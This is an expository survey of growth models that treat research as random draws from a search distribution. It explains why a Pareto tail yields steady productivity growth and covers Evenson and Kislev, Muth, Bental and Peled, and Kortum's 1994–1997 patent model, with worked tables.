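# Pareto-distributed idea draws in models of economic growth and research productivity

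## Productivity growth, ideas and the Pareto distribution

Some models of economic growth treat research as a random search, in which each idea that researchers try is a draw from a probability distribution. Most draws are poor, and the economy produces with the best one so far. Economists turned to these models to explain why growth has not sped up even though research has expanded many times over.

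Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, reports that income per person in the United States, the usual example, has risen at a fairly steady rate of about 2 percent a year for 150 years, an almost twentyfold increase. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that research effort grew by a factor of 23 over roughly the second half of that period, while productivity growth stayed level or fell. If growth rates rose in proportion to research effort, an economy growing at 1 percent a year in the 1930s would now be growing at 23 percent.

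### Productivity and research effort

Productivity here means total factor productivity (TFP), which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Economists cannot observe it directly, so they take the growth of output, subtract what extra workers, schooling and machines can account for, and call the remainder TFP growth. Of the 2 percent growth since 1950, Jones attributes about 0.5 percentage points to more schooling, 0.2 to a larger share of people in work, and 1.3 to TFP.

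Jones attributes 0.3 points of that 1.3 percent to workers and capital moving to where they are more useful, partly because discrimination against women and Black Americans declined. That leaves about 1 percent a year for new ideas, which Jones offers as a rough figure. A study that uses TFP growth to measure new ideas therefore also counts gains from this reallocation.

Ideas differ from other inputs in growth theory because any number of people can use the same idea at once. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, gives the example of a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and a second workforce, but not a second design. If it had also doubled the engineering time and got a 30-megabyte drive, doubling everything would have tripled the storage capacity it produced. This property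 is also why search models keep only the best idea, since everybody can switch to it once somebody has it.

Growth is exponential when the percentage rate stays constant. At 2 percent a year, a quantity doubles about every 35 years, and its annual increase grows with it, from 2 when the quantity is 100 to 20 when it is 1,000. A theory of steady growth therefore has to explain why improvements grow in proportion to the level already reached.

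Research effort is the amount of research being done at a given time. It can be measured by counting scientists, but Bloom and colleagues instead divide national spending on research, software and other intellectual products by the earnings of college-educated men, which gives the number of skilled people the money could have hired. They define research productivity as the growth rate of productivity divided by research effort, and by their figures it has fallen steeply.

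### The idea production function

Growth economists usually connect effort to progress with one equation, the idea production function:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of productivity and R is research effort. The equation omits a constant that multiplies the right-hand side and sets the units.

The exponent λ, the parallel-effort parameter, determines how much the growth rate rises when more people do research at the same time. With λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. With λ = 0.5, it raises the growth rate by only 41 percent, because many of the new researchers duplicate work others are already doing.

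Each doubling of productivity, A, divides the growth rate that a given research effort can achieve by 2^β, where the exponent β is the difficulty parameter. Jones estimates that β is about 3 for the US economy if λ is 1. The country would then need eight times as much research effort to keep growing at the same rate each time its productivity doubled.

Steady growth requires the right-hand side to stay constant, so R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. It follows that

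long-run growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

The 23-fold rise in US research effort is equivalent to growth of 4.3 percent a year. The equation divides this by 3, giving productivity growth of about 1.4 percent. This is the right size, as expected, since β was chosen to fit data of this kind. The ratio λ/β, written r, is called the returns to research effort. It is the number of doublings of A produced by each doubling of cumulative research effort, which is a third of a doubling on the US figures. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies the same equation to software, with A as the efficiency of the programs, and tries to estimate r.

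The two main schools of growth theory also differ in the value of β. In Romer's 1990 model, β is zero, so a constant number of researchers can keep productivity growing exponentially indefinitely. In Charles Jones's 1995 model, β is positive, so exponential growth lasts only as long as research effort keeps growing.

Romer acknowledged that, because of this choice, unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model", but argued that recent history gave no evidence of diminishing research opportunities. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, objects that if β is zero and a fixed share of a growing population does research, the growth rate itself should rise exponentially, which did not happen in the twentieth century.

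If β is positive and the number of researchers, R, is constant, productivity keeps growing without limit, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. A^β rises by the same amount every year, so for β = 3 productivity grows like the cube root of time. If the first doubling takes 10 years, the second takes 80.

The equation measures how quickly improvements get harder, but it doesn't explain why they do, or why β should stay the same from one decade to the next. Random search is a possible explanation, so Kortum (1997) built a growth model on it in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*.

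### Research as a series of draws

*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) describes research in terms of cooking. Researchers try recipes one at a time. Each recipe's productivity is a random draw from a fixed search distribution, and researchers learn it only by trying the recipe. Most recipes are poor, and Jones repeats a story in which the economist George Akerlof, at an early seminar on how many combinations of ingredients are possible, asked whether most of them were like chicken ice cream. Poor recipes do no harm because nobody has to use them, so after K draws the economy uses the best of the K.

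K is the research stock, the cumulative number of draws. A now denotes the frontier, the productivity of the best idea so far. (In models with many goods, A is an average over the best idea for each good.) Since only the best draw counts, ordinary ideas soon stop mattering, and A depends on the upper tail of the search distribution, meaning how quickly the probability of drawing an idea above a given productivity falls as that productivity rises.

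### The Pareto distribution

The Pareto distribution takes its name from the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, who devised it to describe incomes. Scale productivity so that the worst possible draw equals 1. Then

chance that a draw exceeds x = x^(−α)

The exponent α is the tail index. With α = 2, one draw in 4 exceeds 2, one in 100 exceeds 10 and one in 10,000 exceeds 100. With α = 1, one in 100 exceeds 100. A lower tail index makes very large draws more common. A distribution has a Pareto tail if its upper end follows this power law, whatever its shape lower down.

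If the best idea so far has productivity m, a new draw beats it with probability m^(−α) and is at least twice as good with probability (2m)^(−α). Dividing the second probability by the first gives the chance that a new idea is at least twice as good as the current best, given that it is better. This chance is 2^(−α), which is a half if α is 1, a quarter if α is 2, and an eighth if α is 3. It does not depend on how good the current best is, because m cancels in the division.

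For an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x), so the same division gives e^(−m), which still depends on m.

| Productivity of the current best | Chance that an idea which beats it is at least twice as good: Pareto, α = 2 | The same chance: exponential, mean 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 13.5% |
| 5 | 25% | 0.67% |
| 10 | 25% | 0.0045% |

As the best idea so far improves, fewer new draws beat it, whether draws follow a Pareto or an exponential distribution. With a Pareto distribution and α = 2, one draw in 25 beats a current best of 5, and one in 100 beats a current best of 10. The average percentage gain from a successful Pareto draw stays the same as the best rises. A successful exponential draw instead adds the same absolute amount on average, here 1, which is a 50 percent gain on a best of 2 but a 10 percent gain on a best of 10.

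Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, defines the inventive step as the ratio of a new best idea's quality to that of the idea it replaces, and asks which search distributions keep the probability of each step size the same at every level of the frontier. This requires the probability of exceeding xy to equal the product of the probabilities of exceeding x and exceeding y, for all x and y above the minimum. Only a power of x satisfies this condition, so the search distribution must be Pareto.

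Jones (2004), in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*, illustrates the difference by picking Americans at random and recording the tallest and the best paid so far. If the tallest so far is 6 feet 6 inches and someone taller turns up, the chance that this person is more than 5 percent taller is small, and it shrinks as the record rises, since nobody is ten feet tall. For incomes, the chance that a new record exceeds the old one by more than 5 percent hardly changes as the record rises. Jones cites tax data from the early 1990s in which it was flat from $100,000 to $30 million. The question for growth theory is whether ideas are distributed more like heights or incomes.

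Heights have a thin tail, one that eventually falls faster than any power of x. The exponential and the normal distribution (the bell curve) also have thin tails. So does the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, but over the range that most data cover it can look much like a Pareto. Jones reports that a Pareto distribution fits the values of German and American patents well above $500,000, while a lognormal seems to fit the whole range better. The models depend on the far tail, where observations are fewest, so it is hard to tell from data which distribution is right.

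### When the mean is infinite

The mean of a Pareto distribution is α/(α − 1), which is 1.5 for α = 3, 2 for α = 2 and 11 for α = 1.1. When α is 1 or lower, the mean is infinite. Each draw is still finite, but the average of the draws never settles down as they accumulate, because sooner or later one enormous value outweighs all the rest.

The average size of an improvement is also finite only when α is above 1. An undated textbook draft, *Innovation as a search process*, calculates that a new best idea improves on the old one by 1/(α − 1) on average, which is 50 percent for α = 3 and 100 percent for α = 2. The median improvement is much smaller. Half of all new best ideas beat the old one by a factor of at least 2^(1/α), which is 1.41 for α = 2 and 2 for α = 1.

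Economists usually simply assume that α is above 1 in these models, as both the textbook draft and Kortum's 1994 paper do. However, the studies of patent values and scientific output that Jones cites in the 2004 paper typically find tail indices between 0.5 and 1.5, a range that includes values below 1. Those studies measure what a patent is worth to its owner or how many papers a scientist publishes, not the productivity of an idea, so they do not show that the relevant α is below 1, but they do make that possibility hard to rule out.

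The importance of an infinite mean also depends on the type of average used. Kortum measures productivity by the geometric mean across goods, which amounts to averaging logarithms. The average logarithm of an inventive step is 1/α, which is finite for any positive α.

### Notation

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | frontier | productivity of the best idea so far, or its average over many goods |
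| R | research effort | amount of research at one moment |
| K | research stock | cumulative number of draws |
| α | tail index | exponent of the Pareto tail; lower means more very large ideas |
| λ | parallel-effort parameter | how the growth rate of A responds to R at one moment |
| β | difficulty parameter | how fast research productivity falls as A rises |
| r | returns to research effort | λ divided by β |

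The original papers use these letters inconsistently. In Kortum's 1994 paper, λ stands for 1/α, so λ = 0.1 there is a tail index of 10 here. Jones's 2022 paper uses β for the tail index when discussing Pareto draws, and the textbook draft uses θ. Bloom and colleagues use α for research productivity. Many papers also write the idea production function for the absolute increase in A instead of its growth rate, as R^λ × A^φ, where φ = 1 − β. In that form, Romer's case is φ = 1, and the rough US estimate of β = 3 becomes φ = −2.

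## 1976-1993: research as repeated sampling from a distribution

Evenson and Kislev (1976), in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*, took the sampling view of research from the history of sugarcane breeding. Breeders raise thousands of genetically different seedlings and test them, each test being a draw, then multiply the best one without further crossing.

A research station in Barbados bred sugarcane from random crossings between 1880 and 1939. This programme produced ten commercially important varieties between 1902 and 1912, only one from 1914 to 1928, and one more by 1939, along with three minor ones. In 1929 the station began a second programme, which crossed plants deliberately to strengthen desired traits and had produced 14 commercially important varieties by 1939. During those ten years the old programme tested 13,000 seedlings per success, while the new one tested 1,800 per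 success for its first five varieties and 2,700 for the next nine.

In Evenson and Kislev's model, applied research draws from a distribution and basic research changes that distribution. They concluded that returns diminish while breeders keep searching the same distribution, and recover when breeders move to a better one.

However, the shape of that distribution can't be inferred from the Barbados counts. After n independent draws from any continuous distribution, each draw is equally likely to be the best, so the latest is a new best with probability 1/n. This is true whether the distribution has a thin upper tail, like that of heights, or a thick one, like that of incomes.

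### The best of n trials

In the model, a research team runs an experiment of n trials in each period. It compares the best result with the technology in use and switches only if the new one is better. Evenson and Kislev illustrate this with an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail. If the average draw is worth 1/θ, then

expected best of n draws = (1/θ) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

The nth draw beats all earlier ones with probability 1/n, and an exponential draw that beats the current best exceeds it by 1/θ on average. The nth draw therefore raises the expected best by 1/(θn), and adding up these increases from the first draw to the nth gives the formula.

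With the average draw set to 1, the formula gives:

| Number of draws | Expected best | Gain from the last tenfold increase | Percentage gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.93 | | |
| 100 | 5.19 | 2.26 | 77% |
| 1,000 | 7.49 | 2.30 | 44% |
| 10,000 | 9.79 | 2.30 | 31% |

The first 10 draws add more than draws 101 to 1,000 combined. For large n, the sum is about ln(n) + 0.58, so each tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3 times the value of an average draw.

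As long as the distribution stays the same, the formula also gives the frontier A, with the research stock K in place of n. If K grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, and so does A. The percentage growth rate of productivity therefore falls towards zero.

If K grows at 4.3 percent a year, the rate at which US research effort has grown, it increases tenfold about every 54 years. With 10 draws at the start, productivity grows by about 1 percent a year over the first 54 years, 0.7 percent over the next 54 and 0.5 percent over the 54 after that. An exponential distribution with a higher average draw gives the same growth rates, because it raises every entry in the "expected best" column by the same proportion.

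### Why search stops and what restarts it

Trials cost money, and Evenson and Kislev ask when another one is worth paying for. Let y be the yield of the current technology, b the lowest yield in the distribution and r the rate of interest (in this formula only). A single trial succeeds with probability e^(−θ(y − b)) and then adds 1/θ to income in every later year. Its value today is

(1/r) × (1/θ) × e^(−θ(y − b))

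This falls as y rises. Once it drops below the cost of a trial, research ends and technology "will stagnate forever", unless something else changes.

For example, with an interest rate of 5 percent, an average draw of 1, a lowest yield of 0 and a cost of 0.1 per trial, search stops when the best yield reaches 5.3. The expected best yield reaches that level after about 110 trials. If each trial cost half as much, search would stop at 6.0, and the team would run about twice as many trials for a yield 13 percent higher.

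A lower interest rate or a wider spread of candidates can also restart the search. Evenson and Kislev illustrate the wider spread with the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines, which collected 15,000 rice varieties and so gave breeders much more variation to select from.

Their main remedy is basic research, which they model as a steady rise in b. If practical technology falls behind basic knowledge, improvements become easier to find and it catches up; if it gets far ahead, improvements become scarce and it slows down. With a constant number of trials per period, technology eventually improves, on average, at the same rate as basic research raises b.

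The amount of applied research then affects the level of technology but not its long-run growth. Suppose the average draw from a fresh distribution is 1 above b, and basic research raises b by 0.1 per period. Technology settles about 2.3 above b with one trial per period and about 4.6 above b with ten. In both cases it then improves by 0.1 per period.

This prevents stagnation, but the model takes the pace of basic research as given. A constant rise in b also produces linear growth, so exponential growth would need ever larger improvements from basic research, and the model does not explain why these would occur.

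At the end of the paper, Evenson and Kislev sketch another version, in which science opens up new distributions, such as antibiotics or atomic energy. Researchers search each one until further trials no longer pay. Evenson and Kislev then call the technology exhausted, although cheaper research can make it worth searching again. In the steady state, technologies become exhausted as fast as science supplies new ones. Evenson and Kislev (2005) later applied their search model to the crop varieties of the Green Revolution.

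### Muth and the learning curve

In manufacturing, repeated search seemed to yield steady percentage gains. Since Wright's 1936 study of aircraft production, researchers have often found that unit cost falls as a power of cumulative output, a relation known as the learning curve. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) gives a typical cost reduction of 20 percent for each doubling of cumulative output, so the 200th item costs 80 percent as much as the 100th.

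Muth (1986), in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, explained the manufacturing progress curve as the result of random search within a fixed population of technological possibilities. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) describes the searchers as shop-floor staff who look for cheaper techniques as they gain experience. They adopt a technique only if it lowers cost, so the current cost is the lowest found so far.

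In the simplest case, the costs of new techniques are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A new technique then beats the current cost c with probability c, so successes become rarer as c falls, but each success still halves the cost on average. The expected lowest cost after n trials is 1/(n + 1), which is 0.1 after 9 trials and 0.01 after 99. Ten times as many trials cut the expected cost by about 90 percent, however low it already is.

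Muth's result covers a wider class of distributions, in which the chance of drawing a cost within a small distance z of the lowest possible cost is proportional to z^k. As *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) presents the result, the expected gap between the current cost and that minimum after n draws is proportional to n^(−1/k). With k = 3 and a minimum of zero, each doubling of n cuts the expected cost by 21 percent, close to the typical learning curve.

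If the floor is zero and productivity is 1 divided by cost, this assumption about costs gives productivity a Pareto tail. Productivity exceeds x exactly when cost is below 1/x, which has probability proportional to x^(−k), so the tail index is α = k. If productivity is instead exponentially distributed, the probability of a cost below c is e^(−θ/c), which vanishes faster than any power of c as c approaches zero. That is why Evenson and Kislev's example gives fading growth and Muth's gives a power law, although both describe people drawing at random and keeping the best.

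McNerney and colleagues defend the power-law assumption as fairly general, since it covers any distribution of costs with a valid power-series expansion at zero, including the uniform distribution. But this argument applies only if costs can approach zero. If costs have a positive floor, productivity has a ceiling and improvement eventually stops. Muth lists this eventual end of cost reduction among the facts that the theory fits, along with slow initial progress and irregular improvements. A floor is plausible for a single product, but a theory of economic growth over centuries needs a productivity distribution with no upper limit.

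Inferring the tail index from a learning curve is also risky. If costs are spread evenly, k = 1 and each doubling of trials should halve the cost, a much faster decline than is typical. McNerney and colleagues show that connections between the parts of a product can account for the difference. If changing one part means redrawing the costs of d parts together, and the firm keeps the change only when their total cost falls, then cost declines as n^(−1/(kd)). An even spread with d = 3 therefore produces the same 21 percent fall in cost per doubling as a single part with k = 3.

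### Bental and Peled's growth model

Neither of these models explains where an economy gets the resources for ever more search. Bental and Peled (1991), in *Searching for Investment Opportunities*, suggested that growth could provide them. In their model, a firm starts each period with a stock of capital, and each draw uses up a fixed amount of it. After each draw, the firm either uses its remaining capital to produce with the technology it has just found or draws again.

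A firm does best to accept any technology above a threshold that rises with its capital. A firm with more capital gains more from a better technology but pays the same price for each draw. Richer economies therefore search more selectively and find better technologies, which make them richer.

Whether this feedback can keep growth going depends on the distribution. Bental and Peled leave it general for most of the paper and choose a Pareto distribution for a worked example. The threshold then rises approximately as capital to the power 1/α, so with α = 3 a firm needs eight times the capital to double its standard. They find that expected growth can continue if

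capital's share of output + 1/α > 1

With α = 2, capital's share has to exceed a half. If its share is a third, α has to be below 1.5. With an exponential distribution, the threshold would rise only with the logarithm of capital, too slowly to offset the diminishing returns to capital in production.

The example doesn't explain steady growth, though. When the sum exceeds 1, expected growth rates increase as the economy gets richer. In the draft, each generation also searches without the option of using its predecessors' technology. Bental and Peled acknowledge that this ignores how research accumulates, and say they chose some assumptions to make increasing returns harder to obtain.

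In the published version, *The Accumulation of Wealth and the Cyclical Generation of New Technologies* (Bental and Peled, 1996), invention occurs in cycles. *Quantitative Growth Effects of Subsidies in a Search Theoretic R&D Model* (Bental and Peled, 2002) explains the two opposing incentives behind the model. As capital accumulates, a better technology becomes more valuable, which favours search. After a discovery, expanding production with the new technology is more profitable than searching. Firms can now keep the previous period's technology at no cost, and the population of untried technologies never changes, so further improvements require ever more research.

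In the 2002 paper they fit the model to output, labour and capital in the Israeli business sector from 1975 to 1990. The fitted model also comes close to the actual figures for productivity growth and research spending, which they had not used in the fitting. This gives some support to search financed by growth, but a match to 15 years of data from one country is weak evidence about the far tail of the distribution.

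### Patents per researcher

Evenson returned to the subject in 1984 with patent data. Kortum credits that work with documenting a dramatic decline in patenting relative to research across many countries, and with proposing search as the explanation.

If each patent represents a new best idea, the 1/n rule predicts the decline in patents per researcher for every continuous search distribution. Evenson's evidence therefore favoured the search view but did not show which tail the distribution had. To choose between tails, economists also had to explain why productivity kept growing at a steady percentage rate despite this decline.

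The exponential distribution couldn't explain steady growth, because its percentage gains shrink. Kortum had pointed out in 1991 that only this distribution gives constant absolute gains. Bental and Peled had used the Pareto distribution for convenience, to illustrate a model with a different purpose. Kortum was the first to show, in a 1994 paper, that steady growth from a fixed search distribution requires a Pareto tail.

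## 1994-1997: Kortum's model of steady growth from Pareto draws

Kortum wanted one model to explain why research employment in the United States had grown quickly while the number of patents had hardly grown and productivity had risen at a steady rate. In the 1994 working paper, researchers draw ideas from a fixed Pareto distribution, while in Kortum's 1997 article, research can also improve the distribution.

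### Research, patents and productivity from 1957 to 1989

The 1994 paper uses these figures for the United States:

| | 1957 | 1989 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists and engineers in industrial research | 229,400 | 720,200 | 3.6% |
| Successful domestic patent applications | 39,200 | 58,500 | 1.3% |
| TFP, manufacturing | | | 2.0% |
| TFP, all private business | | | 1.3% |

Patents rose by almost half in 32 years, but Kortum reads the series as fluctuating around a constant level. Zvi Griliches had similarly found little trend in domestic patent applications since the 1920s. Patents granted to residents of France, Germany and Britain also showed no trend between 1952 and 1990, though those in Japan increased noticeably. Kortum's count leaves out inventions that their owners patented abroad first, which had grown rapidly but mostly came from foreign research. Jones reports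 that patenting has risen substantially since then.

The 1997 article covers a slightly longer period of four decades. According to Kortum, research employment grew sixfold over that period, or about 4.6 percent a year.

These trends did not fit the growth models of the early 1990s. In most of them, doubling the number of researchers doubled the number of inventions. In Romer's model, inventions more than doubled, since each researcher also benefited from earlier designs. Patents per researcher should therefore have stayed constant or risen, but they fell from 17 per 100 researchers in 1957 to 8 in 1989.

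Empirical economists often assumed that productivity grows in line with the stock of knowledge. If past patents measure that stock, a constant number of new patents each year adds a shrinking percentage to it. Productivity growth should then keep falling, but Griliches noted that it had not.

Patents per dollar of research may have fallen because firms had started to patent a smaller share of their inventions. Kortum had concluded in an earlier paper that this must be part of the explanation, but his 1994 model assumes a constant share, partly because surveys of research managers showed no sign of a decline. A shift of research towards industries that rarely patent, such as computing equipment, could not explain the fall, because patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research had fallen in every US manufacturing industry with data.

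### How draws become patents

The model economy has a large, fixed number of goods. Each researcher has ideas at random times, averaging one a year. Each idea applies to one randomly chosen good, and its quality is a draw from the search distribution. A researcher can patent an idea only if it is better than every earlier idea for the same good.

Researchers in this model can't aim their research at a particular good. Kortum calls this a strong assumption and makes it to avoid two complications. Researchers might otherwise crowd into goods that had seen little progress, and a patent owner might keep researching the same good to shut out rivals.

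Let K be the average number of draws per good so far. By the record rule that also applied to Evenson and Kislev's plant breeders, the Kth draw for a good is a new best with probability 1/K, whatever the search distribution. Multiplying the number of new draws by this probability gives

patents per year = number of goods × growth rate of K

This is an approximation, but it is already quite accurate at 20 draws per good.

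Suppose there are 10,000 goods and K grows by 4 percent a year. When K is 100, researchers make 40,000 new draws a year, of which one in 100 is patentable, so they obtain 400 patents. When K has reached 10,000, a hundred times as many researchers make 4 million draws a year, of which one in 10,000 is patentable, so they again obtain 400 patents.

The number of patents therefore depends on how fast research grows, not on how much research there is. If the number of researchers suddenly doubled and then kept growing at 4 percent a year, patents would double at first, then gradually fall back to 400 as the stock of past draws caught up with the larger research effort.

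All this holds for every continuous search distribution. The shape starts to matter when the model has to explain productivity growth as well.

### Why the distribution has to be Pareto

With a constant number of patents per year, the frontier A grows at a constant percentage rate if patents keep bringing the same percentage improvements. Kortum therefore requires the inventive step to have the same distribution at every level of the frontier.

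Let F(x) be the chance that a draw is no better than x, and let 1 be the lowest possible quality. The requirement is then

F(y) = [F(xy) − F(x)] / [1 − F(x)]

for every current best x and every step y. The right-hand side is the chance that an idea which beats x does so by a factor of at most y. The left-hand side is the same chance when the current best is 1, the lowest quality there is.

The equation is easier to solve in terms of the chance of exceeding a value, G(x) = 1 − F(x). It becomes

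G(xy) = G(x) × G(y)

Suppose a quarter of all draws exceed 2, so G(2) = 1/4. Then one in 16 exceeds 4, because G(4) = G(2) × G(2), and one in 64 exceeds 8. Half exceed √2, because G(√2) × G(√2) must equal G(2). In the same way, G(2) determines G at every fractional power of 2. These powers lie arbitrarily close together and G cannot rise as x increases, so G(2) also determines every value in between. Here G(x) = x^(−2), the tail of a Pareto distribution with index 2. A different G(2) would give a Pareto distribution with a different tail index.

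Eaton and Kortum (1994), in *International Patenting and Technology Diffusion*, describe the same property in terms of truncation. Discarding every Pareto draw below some level z and dividing the rest by z gives the original distribution again.

Kortum thus infers the search distribution from the behaviour of the whole economy, without data on the quality of individual ideas. In his view, a direct test would need detailed data on individual inventions, like the data other researchers were then collecting for pharmaceuticals.

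Only the Pareto distribution keeps growth exactly steady forever, but others come close over a few decades, so the growth record is a weak test of the shape of the tail. At 2 percent a year, productivity did not double between 1957 and 1989. Suppose researchers had instead drawn from a lognormal distribution, with 100 draws per good by 1957 and K growing at 3.6 percent a year. With a spread that gives average growth of 2 percent, growth would have slowed from about 2.1 percent in 1957 to 1.9 percent in 1989. That slowdown would be too small to detect amid the annual fluctuations in productivity.

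The condition for steady growth is slightly weaker in the 1997 article. Jones explains that the search distribution has to be Pareto only in its upper tail.

### From draws to productivity growth

With a Pareto distribution, the logarithm of the inventive step averages 1/α. Each good receives new best ideas at a rate equal to the growth rate of K. Multiplying the two gives

growth rate of A = (1/α) × growth rate of K

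The frontier is therefore proportional to K^(1/α). This is the idea production function with λ = 1 and β = α, so search with a Pareto tail is one reason β could be positive and constant.

The same result follows from looking at all goods at once. For a good with K draws on average, the expected number of draws above z is K × z^(−α). Draws arrive independently, so the chance that there are none above z is

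chance that the best idea is no better than z = e^(−K z^(−α))

Statisticians call this the Fréchet distribution, and Eaton and Kortum (2001), in *Technology, Trade, and Growth*, use it to describe the range of technologies in a country. For α = 2 it gives:

| Draws per good (K) | Best quality, 10th percentile of goods | Median good | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.6 | 12.0 | 30.8 |
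| 400 | 13.2 | 24.0 | 61.6 |

Quadrupling the number of draws doubles every entry. The percentage gaps between advanced and backward goods stay the same. Only the total number of draws matters, not when researchers made them.

The table also shows that the chance of an improvement, which averages 1/K, varies widely across goods. With K = 100, one draw in 43 beats the best idea for a good at the 10th percentile, but only one in 949 does so at the 90th. The next improvement therefore takes longest to arrive for goods that have had the luckiest draws. Eaton and Kortum (2006), in *Innovation, Diffusion, and Trade*, average these chances over the whole Fréchet distribution and also get 1/K.

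If the number of researchers has been growing by 4 percent a year for long enough that K grows at the same rate, then with α = 2, productivity grows by 2 percent a year. If the number of researchers then stops growing, they keep making the same number of draws per year, but these add a smaller and smaller percentage to K.

| Years after the freeze | Productivity growth per year | Patents per year (start = 100) | Productivity (start = 1) | Productivity without the freeze |
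|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1% | 50 | 1.41 | 1.65 |
| 75 | 0.5% | 25 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 175 | 0.25% | 12.5 | 2.83 | 33 |

The growth rate halves in the first 25 years because the research force, held constant, takes that long to double the stock of draws. The next halving takes 50 years and the one after that takes 100. A lower tail index would raise all the growth rates but would not change this timing.

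The example holds the number of researchers fixed, but people in Kortum's model choose whether to do research. Kortum finds that if the labour force stops growing, the economy ends up with no researchers and productivity stops growing. A fixed population whose skills improve at a steady rate has the same effect as a growing labour force.

### Why people keep doing research

In Evenson and Kislev's model, breeders stop searching when another trial costs more than it is likely to earn. Success also becomes rarer in Kortum's model, but each success is worth more.

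A person in the model can earn a wage in production or do research. A researcher who has one idea a year has a 1 in K chance of getting a patent each year. If some people choose production and others choose research, both must pay the same on average, so a new patent must be worth K years' wages. When K is 1,000 draws per good, a patent must be worth 1,000 years' wages, and when K doubles, it must be worth 2,000.

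An idea's value comes from its lead over the next best idea. The owner of the best version of a good can raise the price above production cost by the size of the inventive step before customers switch to the older version. An idea that is 25 percent better than the old one allows a price 25 percent above cost, so a fifth of sales is profit. Consumers divide their spending equally among a fixed number of goods, so sales of each good grow with the economy.

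A patent earns a profit until somebody finds a better idea for the same good. For any existing patent, this becomes more likely every year as research expands. New patents, however, protect better ideas, which fewer draws can beat. When research employs a constant share of the labour force, the two effects cancel, and the average value of a new patent, measured in wages, grows at the same rate as the labour force and K. Research keeps paying as much as production, and the share of workers doing it stays constant.

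Kortum also asks what share a planner would choose who wanted to make people as well off as possible. The answer is

research share = growth rate of the labour force / (α × discount rate)

The discount rate measures how much less people value consumption a year later. With labour force growth of 4 percent, a discount rate of 10 percent and a tail index α of 2, the planner would put 20 percent of labour into research. A tail index of 4 would halve that share, because improvements would be smaller.

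In the 1994 paper, the market puts somewhat more people into research than the planner would. Because firms sell above cost, production workers earn less than the value of what they produce, and too many of them move into research. In Eaton and Kortum's 2001 version, the share of people in research is the same under the market and the planner.

In the 1994 version, a patent also bars others from selling anything between the old quality and the patented one, so its owner keeps the full lead until a better idea arrives. In the 2001 version, later inventions that fall just short of the best one can still force the owner of the best one to lower the price. The excess research thus seems to depend on how much a patent covers rather than on random search itself.

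### Fitting the model to American data

To find the tail index α, Kortum sets the growth rate of K to 3.6 percent, the growth rate of research staff. This is a lower limit because it ignores any increase in each researcher's skills. If research accounts for all TFP growth in manufacturing, 2.0 percent a year, then 1/α is 0.55 and α is 1.8. If it accounts for the 1.3 percent TFP growth in all private business, 1/α is 0.36 and α is 2.8.

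Other economists had already estimated 1/α, but as a feature of production. A common method was to compare productivity growth with growth in the stock of past research, and the model's growth formula relates the same two rates through 1/α. Their estimates were generally no higher than 0.1, which means a tail index α of 10 or more.

When the tail index is 2.8, about one in seven new best ideas is at least twice as good as the previous best, compared with only one in a thousand when the index is 10.

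Kortum uses spending on research to choose between these values. Industrial research and development cost 3.3 percent as much as the total pay of American employees in 1989. The model predicts this share from the tail index and the discount rate:

| 1/α | Productivity growth due to research | Predicted research share, discount rate about 7% | Predicted research share, discount rate about 11% |
|---|---|---|---|
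| 0.36 | 1.3% a year | 20.8% | 14.1% |
| 0.10 | 0.36% a year | 6.3% | 4.0% |
| 0.05 | 0.18% a year | 3.2% | 2.0% |

With 1/α at 0.36, the model predicts at least four times as much research as was actually done. Its prediction is close to the actual amount if 1/α is 0.10 and the discount rate is high, or if 1/α is 0.05 and the discount rate is more ordinary. In either case, industrial research explains only 10 to 20 percent of productivity growth. Kortum accounts for the rest by letting production costs fall at a steady rate for reasons unrelated to research.

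The model reproduces all three trends if draws from a Pareto distribution drive productivity. But it matches research spending only if those draws account for a small part of productivity, which is awkward for a theory of growth through research.

The alternative is that research matters a great deal but inventors capture little of its value. In the 1994 model, an inventor loses a market only when someone finds something better. Real inventors also face imitators, and would do less research if they expected to lose their profits sooner. Kortum calls this explanation more speculative but finds some support for it in patent renewals. Many countries charge an annual fee to keep a patent in force, so an owner who stops paying has presumably decided the patent is no longer worth the fee.

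In the model, better ideas overtake 3.6 percent of a given year's patents in each later year. German owners gave up more than 10 percent of patents that were at least five years old each year, and rates in France and Britain were similarly high. The comparison is rough, since even in the model some patents cover improvements too small to justify a renewal fee. Still, a gap this large suggests that something other than better inventions was eroding the value of patents.

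The calibration also assumes that US productivity growth comes only from US research. When Eaton and Kortum extended the model to five countries later in 1994, they estimated that about half of American productivity growth came from foreign technology. They also included imitation and assumed that people who join research later are less talented at it, so ideas grow less than in proportion to the number of researchers (λ is below 1 in the idea production function). Each of these changes alters the tail index that best fits the data. The 1994 figures alone are consistent with values from about 2 to 20.

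If the model is right, data on individual firms can't narrow this range. In the model, a firm's average productivity rises both when its own researchers discover better products and when rivals' discoveries drive out its worst ones. Kortum shows that these forces raise the average at the same rate. A firm that does a lot of research ends up with more products, but their average quality grows no faster than at other firms. A comparison of firms should therefore find no relationship between research and productivity growth from which to estimate 1/α, even if research causes all growth in the economy.

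### Knowledge spillovers in the 1997 article

In the 1994 paper, a discovery affects other researchers only by raising the standard they have to beat. Kortum left out knowledge spillovers to keep the model simple, but suggested adding them by letting successful research create general knowledge that shifts the search distribution. The difficulty would be to do this while still matching the three trends.

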